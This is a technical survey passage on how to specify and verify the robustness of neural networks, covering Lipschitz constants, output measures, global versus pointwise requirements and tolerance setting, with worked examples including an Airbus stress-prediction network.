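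The same output change can be trivial for one network and serious for another. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) considers a network that shrinks every input. A change in its output may be small next to the change in the input and still be large next to the output itself. Numerical analysts therefore use the condition number, the relative change in output divided by the relative change in input. *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (2023) applies it to whole networks and takes the worst case over all inputs as a relative Lipschitz constant. For one input, one output and very small changes, the condition number is

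|x·f'(x) / f(x)|

On the ramp of the small network, f(x) = 4x and the condition number is |x·4 / 4x| = 1, so increasing the input by 10% increases the output by 10%.

Relative measures break down when the output is near 0. The small network returns 0 at x = −0.05 and 0.2 at x = 0.05. A cap proportional to an output of 0 allows no change at all, so with ε = 0.1 the network fails for every ρ. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) notes that the condition number of an activation function can be infinite and treats this as largely an artifact of measuring changes relatively. The usual repair is a floor:

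‖f(x) − f(x')‖ ≤ max(δ, ρ·‖f(x)‖)

When both inputs are free, either one can serve as the reference, so the smaller of the two outputs determines the allowance. The allowed growth then compounds over a chain of inputs. With ρ = 0.1 and outputs above the floor, ten steps of ε can multiply the size of the output by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

A proportional cap also depends on where the scale's zero is. A rise from 1°C to 2°C is an increase of 100%, but the same rise in kelvins, from 274.15 to 275.15, is 0.4%. For a steering angle, zero means straight ahead, so the cap would be strictest on a straight road and loosest in a sharp bend. That might suit some vehicles, but the engineer should choose it deliberately. Prices and masses cause less trouble because they have a natural zero.

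### Two meanings of "local Lipschitz"

A single constant for all of D has to be large enough for the place where the network is steepest. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, states that upper bounds on this constant can grow exponentially with a network's depth, although the network may be far less steep near a given input. Many researchers therefore work with a local constant, but they use the term "local constant" for two different numbers.

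Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, fix one input x₀ and let the other vary over a region. Their constant is the largest value of

‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ / ‖x − x₀‖

*Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) let both inputs vary over the region. Mathematicians call the corresponding limit at a point calmness when one input is fixed and Lipschitz continuity when both vary. *Lipschitz behavior of the robust regularization* (2008) describes Lipschitz continuity as the stricter condition.

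The small network shows the difference. Let x₀ = −0.1 and let the region run from −0.3 to 0.1.

| Quantity | Value | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at x₀ | 0 | The flat part to the left of 0 |
| Local constant with x₀ fixed | 2 | Between −0.1 and 0.1, where the output rises by 0.4 over 0.2 |
| Local constant with both inputs free | 4 | Between 0 and 0.1, where the output rises by 0.4 over 0.1 |

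All three numbers come from the slopes of the linear pieces. Between two inputs, the output change is the sum of each piece's slope times the distance travelled on it, so change divided by distance is an average slope. When both inputs are free, both can lie on the steepest piece, and the average equals the steepest slope. When x₀ is fixed, the path has to start there and cross any flat pieces in between. Avant and Morgansen work this out for a single ReLU. With x₀ = −1 and inputs up to 1, the constant is 1/2, although the slope reaches 1.

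With several inputs and outputs, the slope of a piece is a matrix, called the Jacobian, of the rates of change of each output with respect to each input. The norm of this matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in the input. For ReLU networks, Nazarov and colleagues equate the constant when both inputs are free with the largest such norm in the region, using a generalised Jacobian at the kinks between pieces.

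This holds only if the region is convex, and they point out that an earlier statement of the theorem omits this condition. Suppose the region consists of the inputs below 0 and those above 0.25. The small network has slope 0 everywhere in this region, but its output differs by 1 between the two sides, which are 0.25 apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/0.25 = 4.

Some papers mix the definitions. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) compares a fixed input with others in a ball around it but calculates the largest gradient anywhere in the ball, which would give 4 in the example rather than 2. The result is still a valid but looser upper bound on the constant with x₀ fixed. *The robust way to stack and bag* (2022) calls a constant local if it covers all pairs of inputs at most r apart. If those pairs range over a whole convex domain, this constant equals the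 global one, because the line between any two inputs can be divided into steps shorter than r, and adding up the changes over those steps gives the same L.

The constant with x₀ fixed suits a requirement that compares every input with x₀. In the example, it correctly implies that the output differs from f(x₀) by at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. It can be wrong for other pairs of inputs. For example, the outputs at 0 and 0.05 differ by 0.2, but a constant of 2 would allow a difference of only 0.1.

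The network's confidence at x₀ does not determine either number. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a two-class classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small training penalty at a point while its local constant there exceeds any given value.

### Measuring the change in output

Both δ and L depend on the output norm. The 2-norm of a change in m outputs lies between its ∞-norm and √m times its ∞-norm. L also depends on the input norm, so Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) attach both norms to the constant in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. For example, a function that adds up the 784 pixels of an image has L = 784 when the input change is measured in the ∞-norm and L = 28 when it is measured in the 2-norm.

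For a classifier, the engineer must also choose between logits and probabilities. A limit on the logits penalises some changes that have no effect on the probabilities, such as an equal rise in every logit. Bounding the differences between logits avoids this.

A limit on the probabilities has the opposite weakness, because softmax can hide large changes in the logits. Luo and colleagues show that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in the 2-norm, correcting a value of 1 in earlier work. A logit change of at most 0.3 therefore changes the probabilities by at most 0.15. But a small change in the probabilities does not guarantee a small change in the logits. The derivative of probability pᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) with respect to its own logit and −pᵢpⱼ with respect to another logit j. With two classes at 50% each, these derivatives are 0.25 and −0.25. At 99.99% and 0.01%, they are about 0.0001 and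 −0.0001, so softmax is almost flat, or saturated.

Suppose two logits are 20 and 0, and a disturbance lowers the first to 10. This halves the gap between the logits, but the leading probability falls only from 99.9999998% to 99.995%, a change of less than 0.00005, which passes nearly any limit. A second fall of the same size would leave the classes tied at 50%. Whether the first fall matters depends on how the rest of the system uses the probabilities. It doesn't affect a display that rounds to whole percentages, but it changes the result of multiplying the chance of error by the cost of an accident, because that chance has risen from about 1 in 485 million to 1 in 22,000.

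Measures designed for probability distributions treat such cases differently. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, and it equals the largest change in the probability of any group of classes. It is easy to explain, but saturation hides changes from it too. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q,

Σ pᵢ·ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

compares ratios instead, so it reacts strongly when a small probability changes several-fold. A move from 99% to 99.9% and a move from 50% to 50.9% have the same total variation, 0.009, but the divergence is about 0.014 for the first and 0.00016 for the second. The order of the two distributions matters as well, since the divergence from 99.9% back to 99% is only 0.007. It also violates the triangle inequality, so the chaining result does not apply to it. A verifier built for ReLUs would have to approximate the logarithms in addition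 to softmax.

When the outputs are different physical quantities, one norm over all of them mixes units. A network might return a speed in metres per second and an angle in degrees, and a single δ would treat one metre per second as equal to one degree. Xu and Sivaranjani designed their method so that it can bound the sensitivity of chosen outputs separately, which they consider crucial in such cases. With a tolerance δᵢ for each output, the limit becomes

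|fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x')| ≤ δᵢ for every i

Dividing each output by its own tolerance turns the separate limits into an ordinary ∞-norm limit with δ = 1, so the chaining result still holds.

Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, considers networks that stand in for slower engineering calculations and sets a separate lower and upper limit for each output around its value at a reference input. The inputs vary within 5%. The two limits need not be equally far from the reference value, which is useful when an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate. However, unequal limits only make sense when the reference input is fixed. If both inputs can vary and an output may rise by up to 3 but fall by only 1, swapping the inputs turns every rise into a fall, so the real limit is 1 in both directions.

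### Whether anyone can interpret L

One paper describes the Lipschitz limit as the most desirable of its four requirements, but calls L the hardest parameter to interpret because most domains have no natural way to decide how much the output may change for a given change in the input. This objection is convincing when the inputs are images and the outputs are class probabilities.

In control, an exchange rate between input and output often already exists. For a cruise controller that turns a measured speed into an acceleration, L is in metres per second squared for each metre per second. Engineers choose such ratios, called gains, when they design controllers without neural networks. If L is 0.5 and the speed sensor is off by 0.2 metres per second, the error changes the commanded acceleration by at most 0.1 metres per second squared.

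This is harder when inputs have different ranges. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, one input is an angle between −0.93 and −0.07, and another is a position between 0.48 and 41.7. A change of 0.1 covers about 12% of the angle's range but only 0.2% of the position's. The researchers therefore rescaled the data so that every input runs from 0 to 1. L then relates a share of the output's range to a share of an input's range, which is meaningful even when the raw units differ.

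L is also easy to interpret when the input and output are the same kind of quantity. If a network predicts a machine's next state from its current one and then takes its own prediction as input, L = 1.1 means that an initial error can grow to about 2.6 times its size in ten rounds, while any L below 1 means that the error shrinks.

Sometimes L needs no interpretation because it is only a step in a calculation, as in the score-gap condition for a safe label. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) uses a version of that condition with a separate upper bound Kᵢ on the Lipschitz constant of each logit. If class j has the highest logit, its label is safe within ε when

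zⱼ > zᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε for every other class i

Multiplying K by ε gives a value in logits that we can compare directly with the score gap, so we don't have to decide whether a given K is reasonable in itself. For example, with Kⱼ = 2, Kᵢ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap must exceed (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3.

With a fixed cap, an engineer can choose ε based on the sensor and δ based on whatever uses the output, without comparing the two. This is a real advantage over choosing L. But if the cap is global and D is convex, chaining still imposes an exchange rate of δ/ε over long distances. For example, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 on a probability, the outputs for inputs 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.5, so the network cannot go from 10% to 90% over that distance, even if the task requires it.

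## Choosing which pairs of inputs to compare

For the same ε and δ, a requirement can be easy to meet or impossible for any useful network, depending on which pairs of inputs it covers. An engineer has to decide which values each input may take and what counts as close.

### Pointwise, regional and global requirements

A pointwise requirement fixes one input x̂ and lets the other vary near it. A regional requirement lets both inputs vary within a region R, and a global one lets both vary over the whole input domain D.

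| Scope | What is fixed | What varies | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The input x̂ | x, at most ε from x̂ | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ |
| Regional | The region R | x and x' in R, at most ε apart | ‖f(x) − f(x')‖ ≤ δ |
| Global | Only the domain D | x and x' in D, at most ε apart | ‖f(x) − f(x')‖ ≤ δ |

If x and x' both lie within ε of x̂, a pointwise limit keeps each output within δ of f(x̂), but the two outputs can still differ by as much as 2δ, even when x and x' are almost equal. For example, the network ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.001 and outputs 0.5 at x̂ = 0.0005. Its output is always within 0.5 of that value, so it meets the pointwise limit δ = 0.5 at x̂ for every ε, yet its outputs at 0 and 0.001 differ by 1. A controller that receives two noisy readings in a row never receives x̂ itself, so the regional requirement is the one that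 describes its situation.

Authors use the word "global" for domains of very different sizes. In the image tests of Fukuda and colleagues, both inputs stay within 2/256 to 12/256 of one seed image, so the requirement is regional in the terms used here. For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, they use the operating ranges from the original benchmark. Athavale and colleagues also include an ACAS Xu network in their 2026 experiments, but they confine three of its five inputs to bands 0.08, 0.05 and 0.05 wide and let the other two range over a full unit. For a network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor features, they let every feature vary over its whole range, from −1 to 1.

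### Why no useful classifier keeps its label everywhere

The chaining argument showed that only a constant network can be label robust at every input of a convex domain. The same holds for any connected domain, meaning one that is not split into separate pieces with a gap between them.

If a network gives the same label to any two inputs in a connected domain D that are at most ε apart, then it gives every input in D the same label, however small ε > 0 is. Let A be the set of inputs that receive some label the network uses. Any input within ε of a member of A is also in A. If some inputs were outside A, they would all be more than ε from every member of A, and D would consist of two pieces with a gap between them. A connected domain has no such gap, so A is all of D.

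*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves this for classifiers with real-valued inputs and illustrates it with a classifier trained on five numbers: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class, and 0.7 and 1 in the other. The trained classifier switches class at about 0.6946, so it is not robust at that point for any ε. But someone who tested only the five training examples would find it robust for every ε below 0.0054, the distance from 0.7 to the switch.

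Rounding the inputs doesn't help much. If each feature moves in fixed steps, an ε smaller than one step allows no change, so every network meets the requirement. Once ε reaches one step, a chain of single steps connects any two inputs, and the same argument applies.

Izza and Marques-Silva go too far in concluding that certifying robustness is futile and that competitions which test networks at sampled inputs reach incorrect verdicts. A proof that the label is stable around 0.7 is correct, and it is useful to someone whose input is 0.7, but it would be a mistake to report it as a property of the whole classifier.

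### Allowing for the boundary

A global requirement for a classifier therefore has to make some allowance near the class boundaries. To compare the options, we turn the small network f from the first section into a classifier that gives class A probability f(x) and class B probability 1 − f(x). On the ramp, f(x) = 4x, so the label changes at x = 0.125. We set ε = 0.1.

The simplest option is to limit how much the output can change but allow the label to flip. This classifier meets the limit δ = 0.4 everywhere, including at the boundary, even though it goes from 70% for B at x = 0.075 to 70% for A at x = 0.175. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object to output-change limits because these allow the label to flip, and people who use a classifier mostly want the predicted class to stay the same.

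**A "not robust here" class.** *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* adds an extra class, written ⊥, for inputs where the network declines to answer. The requirement becomes: if two inputs are at most ε apart, they have the same label or at least one of them is labelled ⊥. The score of ⊥ comes from the paper's condition for a safe label, with Kᵢ again bounding the Lipschitz constant of score i. If class j leads, it is

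the largest value of zᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·r over the other classes i

where r is the radius within which the label has to be safe. Setting r = ε/2 is enough. If two inputs at most ε apart both have ordinary labels, the point halfway between them lies within ε/2 of each, so it must share its label with both.

In the example, both values of K are 4 and r = 0.05, so the extra score is the lower score plus 0.4. At x = 0.15, the two scores are 0.6 and 0.4 and the extra score is 0.8, so the network abstains (⊥). At x = 0.2, the two scores are 0.8 and 0.2 and the extra score is 0.6, so A wins. The network abstains between x = 0.075 and x = 0.175, a band of width ε.

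A network that always answers ⊥ meets the requirement, so the share of real inputs that get an ordinary answer matters as much as the proof. The network in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* was both correct and certified on 63% of handwritten digit images, for changes of up to 1.58 in the 2-norm. The requirement also permits a disturbance that turns a good answer into ⊥. An attacker can exploit this to stop the system, so the system needs a safe way to continue without an answer.

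The guarantee also depends on the K values being true upper bounds. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that earlier certifiers of this kind are, in certain circumstances, unsound in ways that can be exploited. Many of them estimate the bounds by power iteration, which can give values that are too low. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and verified the code itself.

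**Comparing only confident predictions.** In 2024 Athavale and colleagues kept the ordinary classes and restricted the pairs instead. Write conf(x) for the highest softmax probability at x and κ for a threshold. Their requirement is:

for all x, x' in D: if |xᵢ − x'ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i and conf(x) > κ, then x and x' have the same label

Only one of the two predictions has to be confident. In the example, an input is safe if every input within 0.1 of it lies on the same side of 0.125. For class A, this means x must be above 0.225, where the probability is above 90%, so the requirement holds for κ of 0.9 or more.

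To check it, they use two copies of the network in Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and approximate softmax. The probability of class i equals

1 / (1 + e^(s − zᵢ)), where s = ln Σ e^(zⱼ) over the other classes j

The number s lies between the largest of the other logits and that logit plus ln(m − 1), where m is the number of classes. The method replaces s with these two bounds and the S-shaped curve with 35 straight segments. The bounds coincide when there are two classes, but with three the computed confidence can be wrong by about 0.17. The error grows with m, which limits the method to networks with two to five classes.

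The four networks tested had at most 50 units, and each was trained on a public dataset about people. For the network that rates credit applicants, the verifier found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proofs above 0.75, for values of ε up to 1. For the other three, which predict income, bar-exam results and reoffending, it found proofs at thresholds of about 0.5 and above in 50 seconds or less.

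The same idea applies to fairness, by comparing people who differ in a sensitive attribute but are otherwise alike. With ethnicity as the attribute, the verifier took almost three hours to prove the reoffending network fair at a confidence threshold of κ = 0.999. It also returned a counterexample whose true confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore unfair for thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, but the range between is undecided.

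Some of the robustness results may be nearly empty. Athavale and colleagues describe the credit network as robust at every input distance once the confidence is at least 0.75. If the distance is unlimited, any applicant classified with that confidence must share a label with every other possible applicant. But the counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network uses both labels, so no input could reach that confidence and there would be nothing to check. The income and bar-exam networks raise a similar doubt. With two classes, the confidence exceeds 0.5 except at an exact tie, so a threshold of 0.5 excludes almost no inputs. The argument for constant classifiers then also applies to the continuous features. The bar-exam network could reach its 94% accuracy by always giving the same answer if about 94% of the students pass.

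Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can pass vacuously. A developer could deliberately produce such a pass by scaling down the logits. A report of this requirement should therefore give the share of test inputs with confidence above κ for each class.

**Requiring both predictions to be confident.** The 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues weakens the requirement to apply only when conf(x) and conf(x') are both above κ. In the example, confident inputs of different classes are more than 0.1 apart once κ reaches 0.7, instead of 0.9. The network with the extra class started to output a class other than ⊥ at this same threshold. The thresholds match because relabelling every input with confidence at or below κ as ⊥ turns one requirement into the other.

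The weaker version let their verifier prove more within its two-hour limit. The table gives the lowest threshold for which the verifier found a proof, among the few they tried.

| Network | ε | One prediction confident | Both confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier for CERN | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

These tolerances are small. The activity features run from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.01 is half a percent of the range.

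The weaker version permits a small input change that moves the prediction from dog at 95% confidence to cat at 60%. That is acceptable if the system discards every prediction below κ or sends it to a person. If the system acts on the most likely class regardless of confidence, the weaker version does not protect it from this change, and the version that needs only one confident prediction is the right choice.

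Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the score gap instead of the softmax probability and compute the smallest gap that makes a label safe at every input. (They call this threshold δ, but it is not an output tolerance.) They also define a version that forbids only certain label changes, so that a dog may become a cat but not a truck. They found that for a small digit classifier trained to resist attacks, with ε = 0.1 per pixel, the smallest safe gap averaged about 80% of the largest gap the network can produce. The clearest images in the dataset reached only 73%, so the guarantee covered few real digits, if any.

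**Partitioning by category.** Some fairness verifiers group inputs by categorical features, such as occupation or region, and compare only inputs in the same group. According to the 2024 paper by Athavale and colleagues, this assumes that a label changes only when a category does. Within a group, the continuous features again form a connected domain, so income or age could never change the decision. These verifiers don't check pairs from different groups, even if the two categories are practically the same. The method suits decision rules that depend only on categories, but few trained networks follow such rules.

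### Why pointwise checks do not add up

Many pointwise checks can replace global verification if they are dense enough. Suppose that every input in D lies within r of some test point, and that the network meets the pointwise limit (r + ε, δ) at each test point. For any x and x' at most ε apart, some test point t lies within r of x, and therefore within r + ε of x'. Then f(x) and f(x') are both within δ of f(t), so they differ by at most 2δ.

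For the small network on the interval from 0 to 1, ten evenly spaced test points from 0.05 to 0.95 give r = 0.05. With ε = 0.1, each check must cover inputs up to 0.15 away, and the output can change by up to 0.6 over that distance. The guarantee for pairs is twice that, 1.2, which is useless for an output that stays between 0 and 1. With 50 points it improves to 0.88. The true figure is 0.4, but adding points cannot bring the guarantee below 0.8, because it is always twice the change allowed by a single check.

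The number of points is a worse problem. In the ∞-norm, a ball of radius 0.05 is a cube with sides of 0.1, so covering the n-dimensional unit cube takes 10 balls along each dimension, or 10ⁿ in total. No arrangement needs fewer, since each ball fills 1/10ⁿ of the volume. ACAS Xu has five inputs and so requires 10⁵ points, which take about 28 hours to check at one second each. A 28-by-28 image has 784 inputs and requires 10⁷⁸⁴ points.

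Real images fill only a tiny part of that cube, but as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out, nobody has formally described which part. Sampling from a dataset can also miss the worst cases. For the same digit classifier and ε = 0.1, a search around 70,000 dataset images found failures only at gaps of up to 42% of the maximum, while the verifier, which covered every possible image, found them at gaps of about 80%.

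When label robustness is checked on balls that cover a connected domain, any useful classifier must fail at least one check. If every ball had a single label, overlapping balls would share a label, so the whole domain would have only one label.

### Distances that fit the disturbance

Using a single ε for every input treats them all as equally uncertain. When the inputs come from different instruments, each can have its own tolerance εᵢ, as in the definition above. As with separate output tolerances, rescaling turns these into a single ∞-norm limit, here with ε = 1. For categorical inputs, Athavale and colleagues set the distance between two different categories to 1, so any tolerance below 1 requires the categories to match.

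Norms describe some disturbances badly. Moving a drawing one pixel to the right can change a pixel from black to white, which is the largest possible change in the ∞-norm, although a person would hardly notice. A ball large enough to include a brightness increase of 0.25 also includes every other way of changing the pixels by up to 0.25. It is better to describe the disturbance directly, as a function p(x, e) that applies an amount e to the input x:

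for all x in D and all e in the permitted range: ‖f(x) − f(p(x, e))‖ ≤ δ

For brightness, p adds e to every pixel and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do this for seven kinds of change and require the label to stay the same. The table gives the smallest safe score gap for one of their digit classifiers, as a percentage of the largest gap the network can produce. Where the verifier ran out of time, it returned a range. The score gaps for the clearest images in the dataset reached 30%.

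| Change to the image | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| A 5-by-5 black square in a corner | 9% |
| Brighter by up to 0.1 | 15–22% |
| Brighter by up to 0.25 | 29–31% |
| A 9-by-9 black square near the centre | 36% |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 80–81% |
| A shift of 1 to 3 pixels in both directions | 93% |

A black square in the corner hides little of a digit, and the network handles it well. The high figures for small rotations and shifts surprised Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen. One likely reason is that the requirement includes images that look like noise, which the training data did not include. The guarantees for these rotations and shifts cover no image in the dataset. The rotation result applies only to exactly 10 degrees. Their tool checks one angle at a time, so a rotation of 5 degrees needs its own proof.

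Descriptions of this kind need not be symmetric. Brightening an image can turn several grey levels pure white, and darkening the result cannot separate them again. If the requirement should also cover darkening, the range of e must include negative values.

### Edits to text

For text, numerical distance is a poor measure of similarity. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each an identification number. The numbers are arbitrary, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may have nothing in common. The model then replaces each number with a vector. A norm ball around that vector consists almost entirely of inputs that nobody can type, because only finitely many vectors correspond to tokens, and it can exclude synonyms that a user might easily type.

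Counting changed words doesn't work either. "Take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" differ by one word, and a correct answer about the dose has to change. The engineer therefore needs a rule that gives, for each text x, a set E(x) of edits that preserve the meaning for the task. The requirement is then:

for all x in D and all x' in E(x): the distance between f(x) and f(x') is at most δ

For text, a rule about which edits are allowed replaces ε. It might allow different spacing, a corrected typing error or words from an approved list of synonyms. The set of allowed versions is finite but grows quickly. Ten words with four synonyms each give 5¹⁰ versions, or almost 10 million. A tester can try a sample and may find a counterexample, but finding none doesn't prove that the untested versions contain none.

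A series of edits can change the meaning of a text even if each edit preserves it. For example, "warm" may pass for "hot" and "hot" for "scalding", but "warm" does not pass for "scalding". If the rule allows several edits in a row, somebody has to check the last text against the first. Each edit can also change the output by up to another δ.

Choosing how to compare outputs takes as much care as choosing the inputs. For a yes-or-no question, a tester can add up the probabilities of tokens that mean the same thing, such as "yes" and "Yes", and then compare each answer's probability across the two inputs. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.80 to 0.65, the total variation distance is 0.15. Longer answers are harder to compare because a model that picks its words at random gives different answers to the same prompt. The tester has to measure that variation first to avoid mistaking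 it for an effect of the edit.

### Requiring most pairs instead of all

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case requirements are too strict where nobody is trying to deceive the network. They ask instead that the limit hold for most of the close pairs that occur in practice. Let P be a probability distribution over inputs and α the permitted share of failures. In the notation used here, their requirement is:

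Pr(‖f(x) − f(x')‖ ≤ L·‖x − x'‖, given that ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α, for x and x' drawn from P

A fixed cap δ on the change in output could replace the Lipschitz limit. The algorithm first works backwards through two copies of the network to find regions that contain every violating pair. These regions are too large, so it then samples pairs inside them, discards those more than ε apart, and estimates how likely a violation is. If the estimates for all regions add up to more than α, the network fails. The method had not yet been tested when it was published.

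This version does not protect against an adversary, who can look for rare failures and use them repeatedly. It also depends on P, which people usually have to guess. Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown, but then α no longer indicates how often the network will fail in service. Izza and Marques-Silva add that an estimate of P is based on a negligible fraction of all possible inputs, and that an unlikely input can still occur.

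Rare conditions count for even less than their frequency suggests when x and x' are drawn independently. Suppose a car drives in clear weather 99% of the time and in fog 1% of the time, and foggy inputs are far from clear ones but equally spread out. Both inputs are clear with probability 0.99² = 0.9801 and both are foggy with probability 0.01² = 0.0001, so only about one close pair in 9,800 is foggy. The network could fail on every foggy pair and still meet the requirement with α = 0.001.

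Independent draws also make close pairs hard to find when inputs have many dimensions. If each pixel is independently uniform between 0 and 1, two draws are within 0.1 of each other in one pixel with probability 0.19, and in all 784 pixels of an image with probability about 10⁻⁵⁶⁵. In practice, a tester would draw x from the data and add a random disturbance to get x'. This changes the requirement, because "most" now refers to most of these disturbed pairs. Foggy pairs become as common as foggy inputs, at 1%. A network can still meet the requirement with α = 0.01 while failing on every foggy pair, so a condition that matters needs its own α.

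## Setting the tolerances for physical quantities and control

When a network handles physical quantities, both tolerances in an output-change limit can be set from the system around it. The input tolerance ε is the largest error in the measured input. The output tolerance δ depends on τ, the total output error that the rest of the system can accept, and on how much of τ the network's own inaccuracy uses up. If δ is instead set slightly above the measured change in output, the network passes without anyone having checked whether the system can handle that change.

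### Input errors in physical units

In a hypothetical car, a network receives the distance to the vehicle ahead and returns an acceleration. The radar is accurate to 0.4 metres, and its readings are 0.05 seconds old when they reach the network. If the gap can close at 10 metres per second, the delay can add 0.5 metres of error. Rounding to the nearest 0.2 metres can add another 0.1. A worst-case guarantee has to cover all three errors at once, so ε = 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1 metre. For independent random errors, statisticians would take the root of the sum of the squares, which gives only 0.65 metres. That is a fair estimate of a typical error, but the real error can exceed it.

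This ε is for comparing a reading with the true distance. Two readings of the same distance can be 2 metres apart if one is too high and the other too low. A requirement that compares the readings of two radars therefore needs ε = 2 metres.

Most networks receive rescaled inputs, and the tolerance must be rescaled with them. If the engineers subtract a mean of 50 metres from every distance and divide by a standard deviation of 20 metres, a tolerance of 1 metre becomes 1/20 = 0.05. Subtracting the mean shifts both inputs equally, so only the division affects the tolerance. If the network's outputs are also rescaled, δ must be rescaled in the same way.

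Percentage tolerances are riskier because rescaling changes the distance they allow. A distance of 70 metres becomes (70 − 50)/20 = 1 after rescaling. Five percent of 70 metres is 3.5 metres, but 5% of the rescaled value is 0.05, which corresponds to only 1 metre. As with proportional caps on the output, the tolerance is zero where the value is 0, which after rescaling happens at 50 metres.

### The window for the output tolerance

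Let g(x) be the correct output for the true input x, and f(x) the network's output. Two numbers describe the task and the network:

- s is the largest change in g between two inputs at most ε apart
- e is the largest difference between f(x) and g(x) for any x in D

If the true distance is x and the radar reports x', the car acts on f(x') when it should act on g(x). The total error is

|f(x') − g(x)| ≤ |f(x') − f(x)| + |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ + e

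The system accepts at most τ, so δ can be at most τ − e.

The task also sets a minimum. Choose two inputs at most ε apart for which g changes by s. At each of them the network's output is within e of the correct one, so its own change can be smaller than s by at most 2e. No network this accurate can meet a limit below s − 2e. Together, the two conditions give a window:

s − 2e ≤ δ ≤ τ − e

Suppose the correct acceleration can change by s = 0.3 metres per second squared when the distance changes by 1 metre, the network's error is at most e = 0.05, and the car can tolerate a total error of τ = 0.4. Then δ must be between 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35. A value near the top of this range is sensible because a smaller δ could reject networks that are good enough for the car. But e usually comes from tests and may be too low, so it is useful to leave some margin. With δ = 0.3, the total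 error stays within 0.4 even if the network's actual error is 0.1.

With τ = 0.2, δ would have to be at least 0.2 and at most 0.15, so no δ works. Tighter inequalities would not help, because no accurate network can meet this tolerance. For example, two distances 1 metre apart may have correct accelerations of 0 and 0.3. When the radar reports the first distance, an accurate network returns at most 0.05. But the true distance may be the second, and then the output has to be at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

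A more accurate network doesn't help. With e = 0, δ would have to be at least 0.3 and at most 0.2, a wider gap than before. The correct answer changes too much within the radar's error, so the engineer has to improve the sensor or relax τ. If the acceleration changes steadily with distance, halving ε also halves s to 0.15, and δ can then be between 0.05 and 0.15. Relaxing τ to 0.3 instead allows a δ between 0.2 and 0.25.

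The lower end can rise when both inputs are free, because a global limit on a convex domain also restricts changes over long distances. If g changes by s_N over a distance of Nε, the network needs

δ ≥ (s_N − 2e) / N

Suppose the acceleration rises by 0.3 per metre for 5 metres, or 1.5 in total. Then δ must be at least (1.5 − 0.1)/5 = 0.28. The first window shrinks to between 0.28 and 0.35, and the relaxed system with τ = 0.3 no longer has a window.

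The hardest number to find is usually s. Physical equations or a simulation can supply it. An estimate of s from data, like one of the modulus of continuity, can be too low, and an engineer who relies on it may set a δ that no accurate network can meet. Test reports often give an average error, which is too small to use as e.

If engineers had proved the error bound e for every input, they often wouldn't need the limit on output change. The correct output changes by at most s between x and x', and the network is within e of it at x', so the total error is at most s + e. In the first example that is 0.35, which is within the car's tolerance. In practice, engineers usually know the error only at test points. Limiting the output change around a test point lets them bound the error for every reading within ε of it, including untested ones.

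### Aircraft stress prediction at Airbus

Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues at Airbus used percentages for both tolerances in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024). They examined networks that predict the stress in parts of an aircraft from the external loads on it. Maintenance programmes often assume that all aircraft in a fleet have had similar flights, and plan for the worst case. Calculating each aircraft's fatigue separately would avoid unnecessary maintenance, but the usual simulations are too slow, so a network replaces them.

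Each network takes 216 loads, returns 81 stresses, and has two hidden layers of ReLUs. The researchers trained five versions, for between 2 and 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). All five were research prototypes, less mature than the models Airbus was developing for actual use.

The requirement fixes a test point x and lets every load change by up to 5% of its value. For each output i, it demands:

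|fᵢ(x') − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1 if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10

|fᵢ(x') − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 0.05·|fᵢ(x)| if |fᵢ(x)| > 10

The researchers chose these numbers with a safety requirement from Airbus's structural experts in mind. They call it the "bow tie" because its graph is narrow in the middle, where stresses are small, and widens towards the sides, where they are large.

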